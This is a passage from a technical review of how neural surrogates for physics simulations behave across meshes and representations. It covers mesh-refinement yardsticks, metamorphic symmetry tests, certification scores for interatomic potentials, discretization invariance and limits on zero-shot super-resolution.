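The shrinking part falls fourfold at each step, as in a second-order method. Calculating the order from the total error would instead give 1.3 for the first step and 0.7 for the second. The changes between successive predictions, 6 and 1.5 percentage points, differ by the correct factor of four. If those changes do not shrink, there is no evidence that the surrogate is discretization invariant, meaning that its output converges to a single limit as the input grid is refined. In this example the changes do shrink, but the predictions approach a limit that is wrong by 2%.

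### The solver's own change as a yardstick

None of these tests says how much sensitivity is too much. The natural standard is how far the solver's answer moves between the same two meshes:

‖S(x′) − S(x)‖ / ‖G(x′) − G(x)‖

A ratio near 1 means that the surrogate is about as sensitive as the solver. It would be odd to demand a much lower ratio, because the surrogate is trained on the solver's answers, which are themselves uncertain by roughly the amount they change. For flat-sided radar targets, the solver's change is practically zero, so the ratio is of little use and any noticeable variation comes from the surrogate.

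In *AeroZoo*, Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) applied a related yardstick to surrogate error. Their benchmark contains 3,815 simulated flows, covering seven families of shapes and eight kinds of enclosure. For nine cases, including a flat plate and a sphere as controls, they reran the solver on a mesh 1.5 times finer in each direction. One of the finer runs hit a time limit. In the other eight, the velocity changed by an average of 1.4% of the inlet speed, ranging from 0.2% to 4.0%. Repeating a simulation on the same mesh but a different computer cluster changed it by only 0.007%, so the 1.4% is not numerical noise.

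The best surrogate, a transformer called ISLA, had an average velocity error of 8.2% of the inlet speed on 515 test cases, about six times the change from refining the mesh. Another transformer, GeoTransolver, had an error of 15.2%, or 11 times that change. Predicting uniform flow gives an error of 44.0%.

The factor of six needs two corrections, both of which lower it. One is that a single refinement step understates the solver's total error. If the error is proportional to h^p, where h is the spacing, making the spacing 1.5 times finer removes a fraction 1 − 1.5^(−p) of the error. The total error is therefore 1.8 times the observed change for a second-order method and 3 times for a first-order one. In the five cases where the force converged steadily, Sharpe and colleagues found factors of 1.5 to 3.4, and they put ISLA's error at 2 to 4 times the extrapolated discretization error. They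 seem to have obtained the second range by applying factors measured for forces to the velocity field, where the factors may differ.

The two averages also cover different flows. The 515 test cases include crossflow, dual-inlet, confined and hemisphere enclosures, but the nine solver cases include none of these. In the two easiest enclosures, open boxes and spheres, ISLA's errors were 3.0% and 2.6%, roughly twice the solver's change, so a like-for-like ratio for simple flows is probably closer to two than to six.

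Either way, ISLA is less accurate than the solver data it was trained on. The comparison does not measure how much ISLA's predictions change with the mesh, because its numerator is an error rather than a change in predictions. A surrogate could be six times less accurate than the solver and still give nearly the same predictions on different meshes.

How much the solver's own answer changes also depends on which output is measured. Refining the mesh changed the force on the body by a median of 3.7%, and making the first layer of cells at the wall much thinner changed it by 6.9%. The force on the sphere jumped by 19% because the flow was unsteady on the original mesh and became steady on the finer one. A surrogate should not have to reproduce such a jump until someone has worked out which solver answer is right.

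### What can distort the comparison

Solver outputs on two meshes are at different points, so subtracting them usually requires interpolating one of them, which adds error. For the rod with a spacing of 1/16, linearly interpolating the exact solution between grid points gives errors of up to 0.0048, more than the solver's error of 0.0032 at the middle. Sharpe and colleagues used a more careful method and still found an interpolation error of 0.2% to 1.5% of the inlet speed. The upper end is as large as the mesh-refinement change they were trying to measure. Surrogates that accept query points can avoid part of the problem, because they can make both predictions at the same locations.

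The average error also depends on where the mesh points lie. Suppose a surrogate's error is 10% in a small region around a wing, which makes up 1% of the volume, and 1% everywhere else. If half the mesh points lie near the wing, the root-mean-square error over points is 7.1%. If only a tenth lie there, it falls to 3.3%, even though the surrogate's error in each region is unchanged. Weighting each point by the volume of its cell gives 1.4% on both meshes, and Sharpe and colleagues weight their main scores this way. But in a large enclosure, volume weighting can hide errors near the body, so they also report the error within one body length of its surface.

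A third distortion comes from the randomness of training. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, placed surrogates inside a simulation of a collapsing star and counted the steps before it crashed. The simulation was deterministic, and five repeat runs with the same network lasted exactly the same number of steps. The number varied between networks trained from different random starting weights. They concluded that single runs were not comparable, and retrained each configuration at least five times when comparing configurations. Across fourteen networks, they also found a correlation of 0.73 between test error and the number of steps before the crash, which dropped to −0.04 once they accounted for differences between families of networks.

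The spread between training runs may well be smaller for variation error than for survival in a running simulation, because survival is more chaotic than a change between two meshes. The spread doesn't affect the variation error of one particular network, since all its predictions come from the same weights. It does affect comparisons between architectures or training methods, so a claim that one is less sensitive than another needs several training runs of each.

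## Tests that need no reference solution

Most of the measures described so far need a solver's answer for every test case. But theory sometimes fixes how two outputs must be related, even when neither correct answer is known. If a molecule is rotated by 90 degrees, for example, the forces on its atoms must rotate with it, so one can run the surrogate on both versions and compare the results without a solver. The variation error covers the simplest case, in which the two outputs should be equal.

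Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it for programs whose output is hard to check directly. Suppose that T is a change to the input, such as a rotation, and T′ is the matching change to the output. The violation for an input x is

‖S(Tx) − T′S(x)‖

A surrogate with zero violation for every input is equivariant under T. If the output should not change, as with the energy of a rotated molecule, such a surrogate is usually called invariant.

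A violation can also give a lower bound on the surrogate's error. If the true solution obeys the relation and T′ does not alter the size of the output, the violation is at most the sum of the surrogate's errors on the two inputs, so at least one of those errors is at least half the violation. As with the variation error, a low violation does not imply accuracy.

### Choosing a valid relation

A relation that sounds physical may not hold for the case at hand. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, set out a procedure for checking this before running anything:

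1. State the relation and the reason it should hold, such as a law of physics, or the fact that renumbering the nodes of a mesh doesn't change the mesh.
2. Check that the relation's preconditions hold for this particular geometry.
3. Check that the boundaries keep their meaning after the change (an inlet must not become a wall), and work out how the output should change.
4. Set a tolerance larger than the numerical error of the measurement itself.
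5. Run the surrogate on both inputs and give a verdict. Besides pass and fail, the verdict may be that the case lies outside the relation's domain, that numerical error could explain the violation, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

An obvious test for a surrogate of incompressible flow is whether the divergence of its velocity field is zero, since as much fluid flows into any small region as flows out. Li and colleagues deferred this test at step 4, which requires a tolerance. When they measured divergence on a coarse triangular mesh, even the solver's own velocity field had a noticeable amount, so no tolerance could separate a surrogate's mistakes from measurement error. They rejected the same relation at step 1 for air flowing past a wing at close to the speed of sound, because it is false when the density varies, as it did there by a factor of about 2.25.

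### Reordering the nodes and mirroring the flow

Li and colleagues mainly tested MeshGraphNets, a graph network that uses the current velocities on a mesh to predict those a moment later, on fluid flowing along a channel past a cylinder. They shuffled the node numbers, ran the network and put the output back in its original order. The result matched the original prediction exactly, with a relative L2 difference of 0.0 against a tolerance of one millionth. Message passing guarantees this because each node adds up what arrives from its neighbors, and the order of addition doesn't matter. A pass therefore shows only that the code handles numbering correctly and is no evidence that the network has learned anything.

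The network has no built-in mirror symmetry. Flipping the channel top to bottom should flip the predicted flow and reverse the sign of the vertical velocity. On ten consecutive frames from one simulation, the median relative L2 violation of this symmetry was 0.737. That is 34 times the network's median error over one time step (0.0216) and 17 times its mean error (0.044). Li and colleagues describe the gap only as an order of magnitude, because the two numbers measure different things.

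Their caution seems right. The network predicts the change in velocity over a step, but the one-step error is computed on the full velocity after that change is added. If the velocity changes little in one step, even a poor prediction of the change gives a small error. Li and colleagues applied the mirror test to the predicted change alone in a related experiment. If they did the same here, much of the gap could come from dividing by a smaller quantity.

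They also treat the mirror test as a stress test rather than a strict requirement, because the channel isn't symmetric. The cylinder sits 7.2 mm off center, and the mesh does not map onto itself when mirrored. In the worst case, a mirrored node lands about one edge length from the nearest real one, so matching each mirrored node to its nearest neighbor introduces error. The violation was about four times the estimated matching error, but the same mismatch affects both figures, so the ratio alone isn't enough to conclude that the network caused the violation.

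It may be simpler to mirror the whole mesh, including the cylinder, and keep the node numbering. Node 57 of the new mesh then corresponds to node 57 of the old one. The true flow in the mirrored channel is the mirror image of the original flow, whether or not the channel is symmetric, so the test would be exact and would need no node matching.

Li and colleagues instead built an artificial channel with an exactly symmetric mesh and no cylinder, where the strict test applies. The network failed with a violation of 1.10, compared with about 1.41 for two unrelated fields of equal size. Six trained versions of the network, tested on three inputs each, failed all 18 tests. These results show that the networks have not learned exact mirror symmetry. They don't show how large the violation is in ordinary use, because an empty channel is unlike the training data. PointMLP, a network that doesn't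 use message passing, also failed both versions of the mirror test, so the failure isn't specific to message passing.

Li and colleagues tested a symmetry that is built into the network. They trained six small Fourier neural operators on periodic grids and shifted the inputs by a whole number of grid cells. The networks passed all 24 tests, with violations below 0.00001. The same networks failed all 24 tests of a conservation law, so obeying one relation is little evidence that a network will obey another.

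### Faults that the tests miss

Li and colleagues put ten faults into the software around the network to see what such tests can detect. They used three tests: reordering the nodes, mirroring, and comparing the predicted divergence with the solver's. Together, the tests caught five faults. Reordering caught none, because all ten faults treat the nodes the same way however they are numbered.

Some large errors escaped every test because they did not break the relations being tested. The tests missed multiplying the output by any of five factors between 1.1 and 4, since the original and mirrored predictions grow by the same factor. They also missed setting the vertical velocity to zero at every node, because a field of zeros is its own mirror image. When the fault zeroed only 99% of the nodes, chosen by node number, the reordering test caught it every time.

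### Scoring 64 interatomic potentials

A machine-learned interatomic potential is a surrogate that takes the positions and elements of a group of atoms and predicts their energy and the force on each atom. It is trained on quantum-mechanical calculations, which serve as the solver. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) lists the relevant symmetries: shifting, rotating or inverting the whole structure, or swapping two atoms of the same element, leaves the energy unchanged.

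Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, turned these and other exact properties into fourteen tests and applied them to 64 pretrained potentials. Each test measures a deviation d from the exact value and converts it into a score:

score = exp(−d/λ)

The constant λ sets how strict the test is. A deviation of zero gives a score of 1, a deviation of λ gives 0.37, and a deviation of 3λ gives 0.05.

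For the rotation test, Hänseroth and Dreßler apply eight random rotations to a cluster of 13 atoms. The energy should stay the same and the forces should turn with the cluster. They add the average change in energy, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), to the average mismatch in the forces, in meV per angstrom (Å, a tenth of a nanometer), with λ = 1. The test is strict because a change of 1 meV in the whole cluster is less than 0.08 meV per atom, while the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 26 meV.

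The other representation changes use a crystal. A crystal repeats, so a program stores only one box of it, the unit cell.

- To change the unit cell, Hänseroth and Dreßler replace one edge of the box with the sum of two edges. The new box is slanted but has the same volume and describes the same crystal, so the energy and forces should not change.
- For supercell replication, they store 2 × 2 × 2 copies of the box as one larger box. The energy should be exactly eight times as large, with the same forces in every copy.
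- For rigid translation, they slide all the atoms together across the cell, stopping at 16 positions. The energy should stay constant.
- For atom order, they shuffle the list of atoms, much as Li and colleagues shuffled nodes.

They add up the deviations from these four comparisons, on the same scale of 1 meV per atom for the energy, and publish one combined score. Here are some of the results:

| Potential | Rotation | Other four changes combined |
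|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 (medium) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| MatterSim-v1 (1M) | 0.901 | 0.989 |
| M3GNet | 0.980 | 0.292 |
| UMA-S-1p1 | 0.654 | 0.974 |
| UMA-S-1p2 | 0.913 | 0.000 |
| EquiformerV2-31M-OAM | 0.020 | 0.732 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.996 |
| ORB-v2 | 0.000 | 0.176 |
| AllScaIP-md-conserving | 0.000 | 0.149 |

Potentials with built-in rotational symmetry, such as the MACE, GRACE and NequIP families, score above 0.98 on rotation. The PET, ORB and AllScaIP families learn the symmetry from data and score close to zero. Hänseroth and Dreßler warn that single precision lowers some scores, but NequIP also uses single precision, so rounding can't explain the scores near zero. An equivariant design doesn't guarantee a high score, since the two versions of EquiformerV2, an equivariant transformer, score only 0.05 and 0.02.

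The combined score catches other problems. AllScaIP lets every atom in the box exchange information with every other, and Hänseroth and Dreßler find that the supercell comparison exposes this. M3GNet uses only nearby atoms, so they suspect the fault lies in its code for finding neighbors in slanted boxes, not in the network itself. They don't discuss the drop from 0.974 to 0.000 between two releases of UMA-S, and the combined score doesn't show which of the four changes caused it.

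The overall grade is the geometric mean of all the applicable scores, so a single very low score has a large effect. Grades range from 0.95 to 0.01. PET-OAM-XL gets 0.11 overall, although its thirteen scores other than rotation have a geometric mean of about 0.76. The published figures imply that its rotation deviation exceeded 20 for every element tested. That could mean, for example, an energy change of 10 meV for the cluster and a force mismatch of 10 meV/Å.

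High scores don't make a potential accurate. The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula for pairs of atoms, scores 0.99 overall but describes real materials poorly. Passing the symmetry tests doesn't guarantee stable simulations either. Hänseroth and Dreßler retrained a MACE potential in three ways on 572 calculations of one material. The version with the lowest force error passed the tests for rotation and the other representation changes to machine precision, but failed several other tests. When it was used to simulate a sulfur crystal, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps and the simulation then broke down.

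### How much of the error comes from orientation

The certificate's scale is absolute, so a low score doesn't show whether the rotation error is large compared with the potential's other errors. One can find out by rotating the input, making a prediction, rotating the output back and repeating this for many rotations. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) defines the equivariance error as the standard deviation of these results, which is zero only for an exactly equivariant model. The variation error is closely related, because the mean squared difference between the results for two random orientations is twice the square of the equivariance error.

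If y is the correct answer, the total squared error splits into two parts:

mean ‖z_R − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + mean ‖z_R − μ‖²

The cross term vanishes because the differences z_R − μ average to zero. The last term is the squared equivariance error, and the other is the error that would remain after averaging over all rotations.

In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) tracked how much of the squared error came from imperfect rotational equivariance. They trained EScAIP, a transformer that predicts forces and has no built-in rotational symmetry, on randomly rotated examples. Within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, this share fell to about 0.1% on held-out molecules. In their standard run it later rose to 0.3%, because the equivariance error leveled off while the rest of the error kept falling. Since the errors are squared, a 0.1% share corresponds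 to about 3% of the error's size.

Domina and colleagues found larger ratios for a PET potential trained on a wide range of materials. Its median equivariance error was 10% of its ordinary error for energies and 31% for directly predicted forces. The square of 31% is about a tenth, so even perfect averaging over rotations would remove only a small part of the squared force error. PET's score of zero on the certificate is compatible with these results because the certificate uses a much stricter scale. The certificate's small clusters may also be harder for the potentials than the structures in a typical test set.

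Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, 2026) give a rough explanation of why developers leave rotations to training but build in other symmetries. They estimate how many altered copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry. Rotations take about 20,000 copies, which is feasible, especially as large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Translations take about a million copies for a periodic box 10 Å wide, and what the network learned would not carry over to coordinates outside the training range. Learning that the order of 30 neighboring atoms doesn't matter would take 30! copies, or about 3 × 10³².

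### When approximate symmetry changes a result

Even a small rotation error could distort a simulation if it always pushed in the same direction. Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, looked for such effects with a PET potential trained on 1,593 configurations of bulk water, each randomly rotated at every training pass. They simulated 512 water molecules at room temperature for a nanosecond, with and without averaging the model's predictions over rotations. The molecules had almost no preferred direction in space, and averaging left the liquid's structure and diffusion essentially unchanged. In ice, averaging changed the forces by less than 1 meV/Å, compared with forces of about 1,000 meV/Å.

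For a single water molecule in empty space, however, the potential exerted a small torque where there should be none, and the molecule's axis of rotation slowly drifted. At a fixed temperature, the molecule also took some orientations slightly more often than others. This case is far from the training data, which contained only bulk water. Langer and colleagues call the example perhaps contrived, but warn that no amount of testing can rule out worse cases.

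Two years later, Bigi and colleagues reached a broadly favorable conclusion about much larger PET models. On a benchmark for predicting which crystals are stable, their model matched the best equivariant ones. They averaged its predictions over rotations, but this significantly changed only the relaxed geometries. They advise care when optimizing geometries, where a program moves the atoms until the forces vanish, and when calculating crystal vibrations.

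Bigi and colleagues' main example is titanium. Without thermal motion, its body-centered cubic structure is unstable, but the forces on the atoms are zero by symmetry, so an exactly equivariant potential leaves the atoms where they are. PET predicts a slightly uneven stress, which is enough to push the crystal into a different, locally stable structure. Averaging over rotations delays the change but doesn't prevent it. Bigi and colleagues call such symmetry breaking benign and possibly even beneficial. It may help researchers looking for stable structures, but it gets in the way of studying the cubic one.

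They also relaxed 256,963 crystals and checked whether each kept its original symmetry:

| Forces | Kept symmetry, tolerance 0.01 Å | Kept symmetry, tolerance 0.1 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the energy | 70% | 88% |
| Predicted directly | 16% | 81% |

Most of the distortions with direct forces were therefore smaller than 0.1 Å. Averaging over rotations and inversions raised the figure from 16% to 77%. Small distortions can still matter in automated work because software that detects a lower symmetry may plot the crystal's vibrations along a different path. Overall properties such as the distribution of vibration frequencies hardly change if the forces are computed from the energy, at least when the structure is stable.

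The usual remedies require little computation compared with a quantum-mechanical calculation. Langer and colleagues averaged over 36 orientations, half of them mirrored, and reduced the computation by doing so only at every tenth step. Randomly rotating the structure before each step also lets the errors cancel over time, with almost no extra computation. If the crystal's symmetry is known, one can also remove the parts of the forces that would break it.

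Disagreement between a model's predictions for different orientations of the same input can warn of other errors. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) examined poorly predicted infrared spectra. In 44 of 61 cases, the strong peak furthest from the reference was among the three most sensitive to orientation, compared with 14 expected by chance. The study concludes that broken symmetry is probably a symptom of gaps in the training data, not the cause of the bad predictions. If so, averaging over rotations would remove the disagreement but leave the underlying problem.

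Quantum-mechanical solvers also break these symmetries if they store their fields on a grid in space. *Real-space grids and the Octopus code* (2015) explains that an atom on a grid point has a slightly different energy from one between grid points. This is called the "egg-box effect" because the energy rises and falls like the surface of an egg box as the atom moves. The false forces can be more troublesome than the false energies. *The SIESTA method for ab initio order-N materials simulation* notes that these forces are proportional to the height of the energy variation and inversely proportional to the distance over which it repeats. For example, an energy that varies by 5 meV either side of its average every 0.53 Å gives false forces of up to 59 meV/Å.

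The size of the effect depends heavily on the grid and the method. *Real-space electronic-structure calculations with full-potential all-electron precision for transition-metals* (2010) reports a change of about 1 meV per atom when an atom moves by half a grid spacing, compared with about 4 meV in an earlier scheme. Rotation causes similar errors. *Multipole-Preserving Quadratures for Discretization of Functions in Real-Space Electronic Structure Calculations* (2015) reports errors above 100 meV per atom for a hydrogen molecule rotated on a coarse grid. On the certificate's scale, an energy change of 4 meV per atom under translation would limit the combined score to 0.02. Solver users can reduce the effect by refining the grid, much as PET users can reduce the rotation error by averaging over more orientations.

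## Why training on one representation leaves the others undetermined

Two surrogates can agree on every training example and still disagree about the same object in another representation. Suppose a network must predict the total heat supplied to the rod from the heater values f_1, …, f_N, and every training example uses 64 points. Both of these formulas fit the examples equally well:

- A: (1/N) Σ f_i
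- B: (1/64) Σ f_i

On 64 points, A and B are the same formula, so nothing in the training data favors A over B. If someone supplies the same heating pattern on 128 points, A gives nearly the same answer as before, but B gives about twice as much.

The general argument has four steps:

1. Let E(p) be the encoding of a physical problem p that the developers use in training, and u_p the solver's answer. The loss adds up ‖S_θ(E(p)) − u_p‖² over the training problems, so it depends on the surrogate's output only at the inputs E(p).
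2. Let E′(p) be another encoding of the same problem. The surrogate should give matching outputs for E(p) and E′(p), but no term in the loss compares them.
3. Take any surrogate that fits the data, and add to it a function that is zero at every training input. The loss stays the same, while the output at E′(p) can now be anything.
4. Something other than the data therefore determines the output at E′(p). One influence is the architecture, which limits the functions a network can represent. Another is the training procedure, which may favor some functions, often smoother ones, over others that fit equally well.

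More examples in the same encoding don't remove the ambiguity. *Operator Learning* (Subedi and Tewari, 2025) counts a learning method as successful if its average error approaches the best possible for its class of models as the number of examples grows. That average covers only inputs from the training distribution. If that distribution contains only 64-point grids, formula B meets the standard. This is why *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues, 2025) treats a change of resolution as a form of distribution shift.

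Architecture can make a large difference to a network's accuracy on grids it was not trained on. Berner and colleagues trained several networks on the same 10,000 simulated flows, all on a 128 × 128 grid. A Fourier neural operator and a transformer kept about the same error on coarser and finer grids, but a U-Net, a convolutional network widely used for images, was accurate only on the training grid.

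A surrogate trained on one representation may still be accurate on others, even though the training data don't determine its output there. In *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026), one-dimensional neural operators trained on 128 points had 1.2% to 2.9% less error on 256 and 512 points than on the training grid. The same study found that a design suited to new resolutions may be less suited to new geometry. When the obstacles in a two-dimensional flow were in new places, a Fourier neural operator's error was about 50% higher than a convolutional network's.

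Taken strictly, the argument also applies to a new wing shape in the usual kind of mesh, yet surrogates often handle new shapes well. An ordinary test set contains new shapes in the training encoding, so a low test error is evidence about new shapes but not about new meshes. Developers also know in advance how the outputs for two representations of the same input should match, so they can build that match into the architecture or the training, which they can't do for the effect of a new shape.

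### Discretization invariance

Neural operators are an attempt to determine by design how a model behaves on discretizations it wasn't trained on. In *Neural Operator*, Kovachki, Li and colleagues (2021) require a discretization-invariant model with a fixed number of weights to accept input values at any set of points, give an output at any point, and converge to a single map between functions as the input points fill the domain.

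The convergence requirement has a precise form. A discrete refinement is a sequence of point sets X_1, X_2, X_3 and so on, each containing the one before, that eventually comes within any chosen distance of every location in the domain. Write f|X_n for the values of an input function f at the points of X_n, and S_θ(f) for the surrogate's limiting output. As Berner and colleagues state it, the condition is

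sup_{f ∈ K} ‖S_θ(f|X_n) − S_θ(f)‖ → 0 as n → ∞

for every discrete refinement and every compact set K of input functions. The symbol "sup" stands for the largest difference over K. Roughly, a set is compact if a finite number of its members can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy.

The condition covers every refinement, whereas the version in *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) starts from one given refinement. This matters because a network could converge along each refinement but reach different limits, depending on where the points are densest. If the limit is always the same, predictions from two sufficiently fine grids must be close to each other, by the same triangle inequality argument as for solvers.

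Like a low variation error, the condition doesn't imply accuracy, and it sets no rate of convergence. *Martingale Neural Operators* (2026) points out that its model can run on many grids, but that a guaranteed error rate would need further assumptions, so one still has to measure how well the model transfers.

Researchers also disagree about which networks qualify. Kovachki and colleagues write that ordinary convolutional networks don't converge as the grid gets finer, because each layer covers a smaller region. Berner and colleagues reply, in effect, that such layers do converge, but to a map whose output at each point depends only on the input at that point, which is rarely the goal.

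In *Discretization-independent operator learning for partial differential equations*, Hauck and Zhang (2025) note that the field has no agreed definition of discretization independence. Some definitions require a model's discrete version to converge to its continuous version, while a stricter one requires the two to be exactly equal. Hauck and Zhang propose describing each model by its effective discretization set, the set of discretizations on which it validly approximates its continuous version. For a Fourier neural operator, this set contains only uniform grids because the fast Fourier transform needs them, so the claim that neural operators work on any mesh does not hold for this model.

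### When a finer output grid is out of reach

Discretization invariance concerns the points that describe the input, whereas zero-shot super-resolution concerns where the output is evaluated. Subedi and Tewari separate the two in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* by giving the surrogate the whole input function, which leaves no input grid to refine and makes discretization invariance hold trivially. The training outputs are available only at N evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, while the test grid has mN points, including the original N.

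Their example uses maps of the form

G(v)(y) = s(y) ∫₀¹ x v(x) dx

The integral reduces the input v to one number, I. The factor s(y) is chosen independently at random to be +1 or −1 at each grid point. All inputs lie between a positive constant a and 1, so I is at least a/2.

On the training grid this is very easy to learn. Dividing the output of a single example by I gives the sign at all N points, and from then on every prediction at those points can be exact. At a new point, the correct value is equally likely to be I or −I. If the surrogate predicts p, its average squared error over the two cases is

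½(p − I)² + ½(p + I)² = p² + I² ≥ a²/4

The best choice is p = 0, which still leaves an error of I². New points make up a fraction 1 − 1/m of the test grid, so the mean squared error is at least

(a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

For a = 1, the input is 1 everywhere and I is 1/2. The bound then gives:

| Test grid finer by a factor m | Lowest mean squared error | As a relative L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 71% |
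| 4 | 0.188 | 87% |
| 8 | 0.219 | 94% |

More data can't help, because every example contains the same N signs and no information about the others. A larger network can't help either, because the bound applies to any prediction method. When Subedi and Tewari trained a Fourier neural operator on this problem at 128 points, its relative error was 0.7% at that resolution, 96% at 256 points and 123% at 512. Guessing the new signs at random would give similar errors, 100% at 256 points and 122% at 512.

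The published theorem is slightly stronger than its proof supports. As worded, a single map makes every method fail, but a method that happened to output that map would make no error. The proof shows that each method fails on average over the random signs, and therefore fails for at least one choice of signs. The theorem also allows inputs that change sign, for which I could be zero, whereas the proof assumes that v is at least a everywhere. The main conclusion still holds after both corrections.

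A more serious reservation is that the example is remote from physics. The random signs occur only where y is rational, and everywhere else s(y) = y. The rationals have total length zero, so an error integrated over the interval would be the same for every choice of signs. The maps differ on the test only because the grid points are rational, and no realistic solver output behaves like this.

The same ambiguity arises with smooth functions. Adding a ripple A sin(πNy) to a correct output changes nothing at the points 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on, but shifts the output by ±A halfway between them. Data on the coarse grid can't rule out the ripple without some limit on how fast the output can vary.

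### What smoothness makes possible

Subedi and Tewari show that such a limit is enough. A function w is Hölder continuous if

|w(y) − w(z)| ≤ c |y − z|^α

for every pair of points, with a fixed constant c and an exponent α greater than 0 and at most 1. For α = 1, c is a limit on the slope. The ripple's steepest slope is πNA, so limiting its slope to c keeps its height below c/(πN).

Suppose that both the true outputs and the surrogate's outputs satisfy the condition. Let y be a new point and z a training point at a distance of at most β. Between z and y, the true output and the prediction can each change by at most cβ^α. The error at y is therefore at most the error at z plus 2cβ^α. For uniform grids in d dimensions with N training points in each direction, squaring and averaging gives

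E_fine ≤ 2 E_coarse + 8c² (√d/N)^{2α}

where E_fine and E_coarse are mean squared errors on the two grids. More training examples can reduce the coarse-grid error. The other term covers the gaps between training points, and only a finer training grid reduces it. Neither term grows as the test grid becomes finer.

The bound proves that transfer is possible, but it greatly overestimates the error for smooth fields. For the rod with temperature sin(πx), the slope limit is π. Even if a surrogate makes no error at 64 training points, the bound allows a root-mean-square error of 14% of the peak temperature between them. Linear interpolation between the correct values would be off by at most 0.03% of the peak.

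Irregular meshes need more care because a training grid on one region barely constrains the output in a distant region, however smooth the output is. Many test points may also crowd around a single training point. A large error at that point barely affects the average error on the training grid, but it may dominate the average on the test grid. The general form of the theorem therefore includes the largest number of test points that share a nearest training point.

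Many equations have solutions that are smooth enough:

- For linear equations, the solution is an integral of the input against a Green's function, which gives the response at y to a unit source at x. If the Green's function is Hölder continuous in y, with the same constant for all x, so is the solution. The rod qualifies with α = 1, because its response to a unit source is made of two straight lines with slopes of at most 1.
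- In Darcy flow, the pressure is Hölder continuous inside the domain if the permeability and the source are bounded and the permeability stays above a positive minimum. This is true even if the permeability jumps from one material to another.
- The inviscid Burgers equation, which has no friction to smooth the flow, fails the condition because it develops shocks, where the solution jumps. In Subedi and Tewari's test, a surrogate's error rose from 5.8% on the 128-point training grid to 20.5% on 512 points.

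Smooth solutions alone don't guarantee good transfer. In *Neural Operator Processes for Probabilistic Operator Learning under Partial Observations*, the Darcy flow surrogates didn't regain their accuracy on the finer grid even when given proportionally more observations. The surrogate's outputs must be smooth too. A Fourier neural operator's layers satisfy the Hölder condition under mild assumptions, but the constant c depends on the learned weights, and a very large c makes the bound useless.

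The bound above also assumes that the whole input function is available. If the input comes on a grid, Subedi and Tewari's bound doubles and gains a term for the difference between the surrogate's output on that grid and its limiting output. Discretization invariance complements smoothness of the output but can't replace it, because it only makes this added term vanish as the input grids become finer.

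### Why a fine training grid often transfers well

Berner and colleagues explain the successes by splitting up the error. Let X be the training grid, X′ a new grid, and D(X) a bound on the difference between the surrogate's output on X and its limiting output. This is the discretization error of the network's own layers, not the solver's. The triangle inequality gives

error on X′ ≤ error on X + D(X) + D(X′)

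The error on X has three sources. Approximation error is the error of the best network of this design. Optimization error is the difference between that network and the trained one. The third source is D(X) again, so the full bound is

error on X′ ≤ approximation error + optimization error + 2D(X) + D(X′)

If both grids are finely spaced, D(X) and D(X′) are small, and the surrogate should be about as accurate on the new grid as on the old one.

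A coarse training grid can cause trouble even for a surrogate that is perfect on it. Consider a surrogate with a single weight θ that estimates the total heat as

θ · (1/N) Σ f(i/N), with i running from 0 to N − 1

Suppose the heating always has the form f(x) = bx, so the correct total is b/2. The sum is slightly too small because it uses the left end of each interval. Training makes up for this exactly by setting θ to N/(N − 1). On a much finer grid, the sum is nearly correct but the compensation remains:

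| Training points | Learned θ | Error on a very fine grid |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.333 | 33% |
| 16 | 1.067 | 6.7% |
| 64 | 1.016 | 1.6% |

All three surrogates are discretization invariant and have zero error on their training grids, but they differ in how much grid error their trained weights cancel. Real networks can cancel grid error in many more ways.

This analysis doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because Berner and colleagues measure the error on X over the whole output field. That error can be large even when the test error at the training points is zero, unless the output is smooth between the points. The inequality is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them, because Berner and colleagues leave out the error from having limited training examples, and because D(X) covers every possible setting of the weights and so may be far larger than the trained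 network's discretization error.

### A limit for invertible networks

The split also assumes that a network's finite versions approach its continuous one. In *Can neural operators always be continuously discretized?*, Furuya, Puthawala and colleagues (2024) found an obstacle when every version must be invertible, meaning that one can recover the input from the output. They considered procedures that turn each smoothly invertible map between functions into invertible maps on finite lists of numbers, which converge to the original as the lists grow. They proved that no such procedure can be continuous, so some maps that are almost identical in the continuum must have finite versions that are far apart.

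The proof depends on orientation. In a finite number of dimensions, an invertible linear map either preserves orientation and has a positive determinant, or reverses it, as a mirror reflection does, and has a negative one. No continuous path of invertible maps joins the two kinds, because the determinant would have to pass through zero, where the map isn't invertible. In infinitely many dimensions such a path can exist, but somewhere along it the finite-dimensional versions of the maps have to jump from one orientation to the other.

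Furuya and colleagues also identify layers that avoid the problem. A layer F is strongly monotone if, for some positive constant α,

⟨F(x) − F(z), x − z⟩ ≥ α‖x − z‖²

for all inputs x and z, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The determinant of its derivative then stays positive in every finite version, so the orientation can't flip. A layer that adds a sufficiently gentle correction to its input has this property. A broader class, whose layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs by more than fixed factors, can be built from strongly monotone layers and at most one reflection.

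The theorem matters most for generative models that rely on invertible maps. Most surrogates don't need to be invertible, and invertibility would be a poor requirement for many physical processes. Heat flow, for example, smooths out fine detail so strongly that recovering the starting temperatures is impractical. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why an ordinary surrogate's predictions change with the mesh.

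## Aliasing on regular grids

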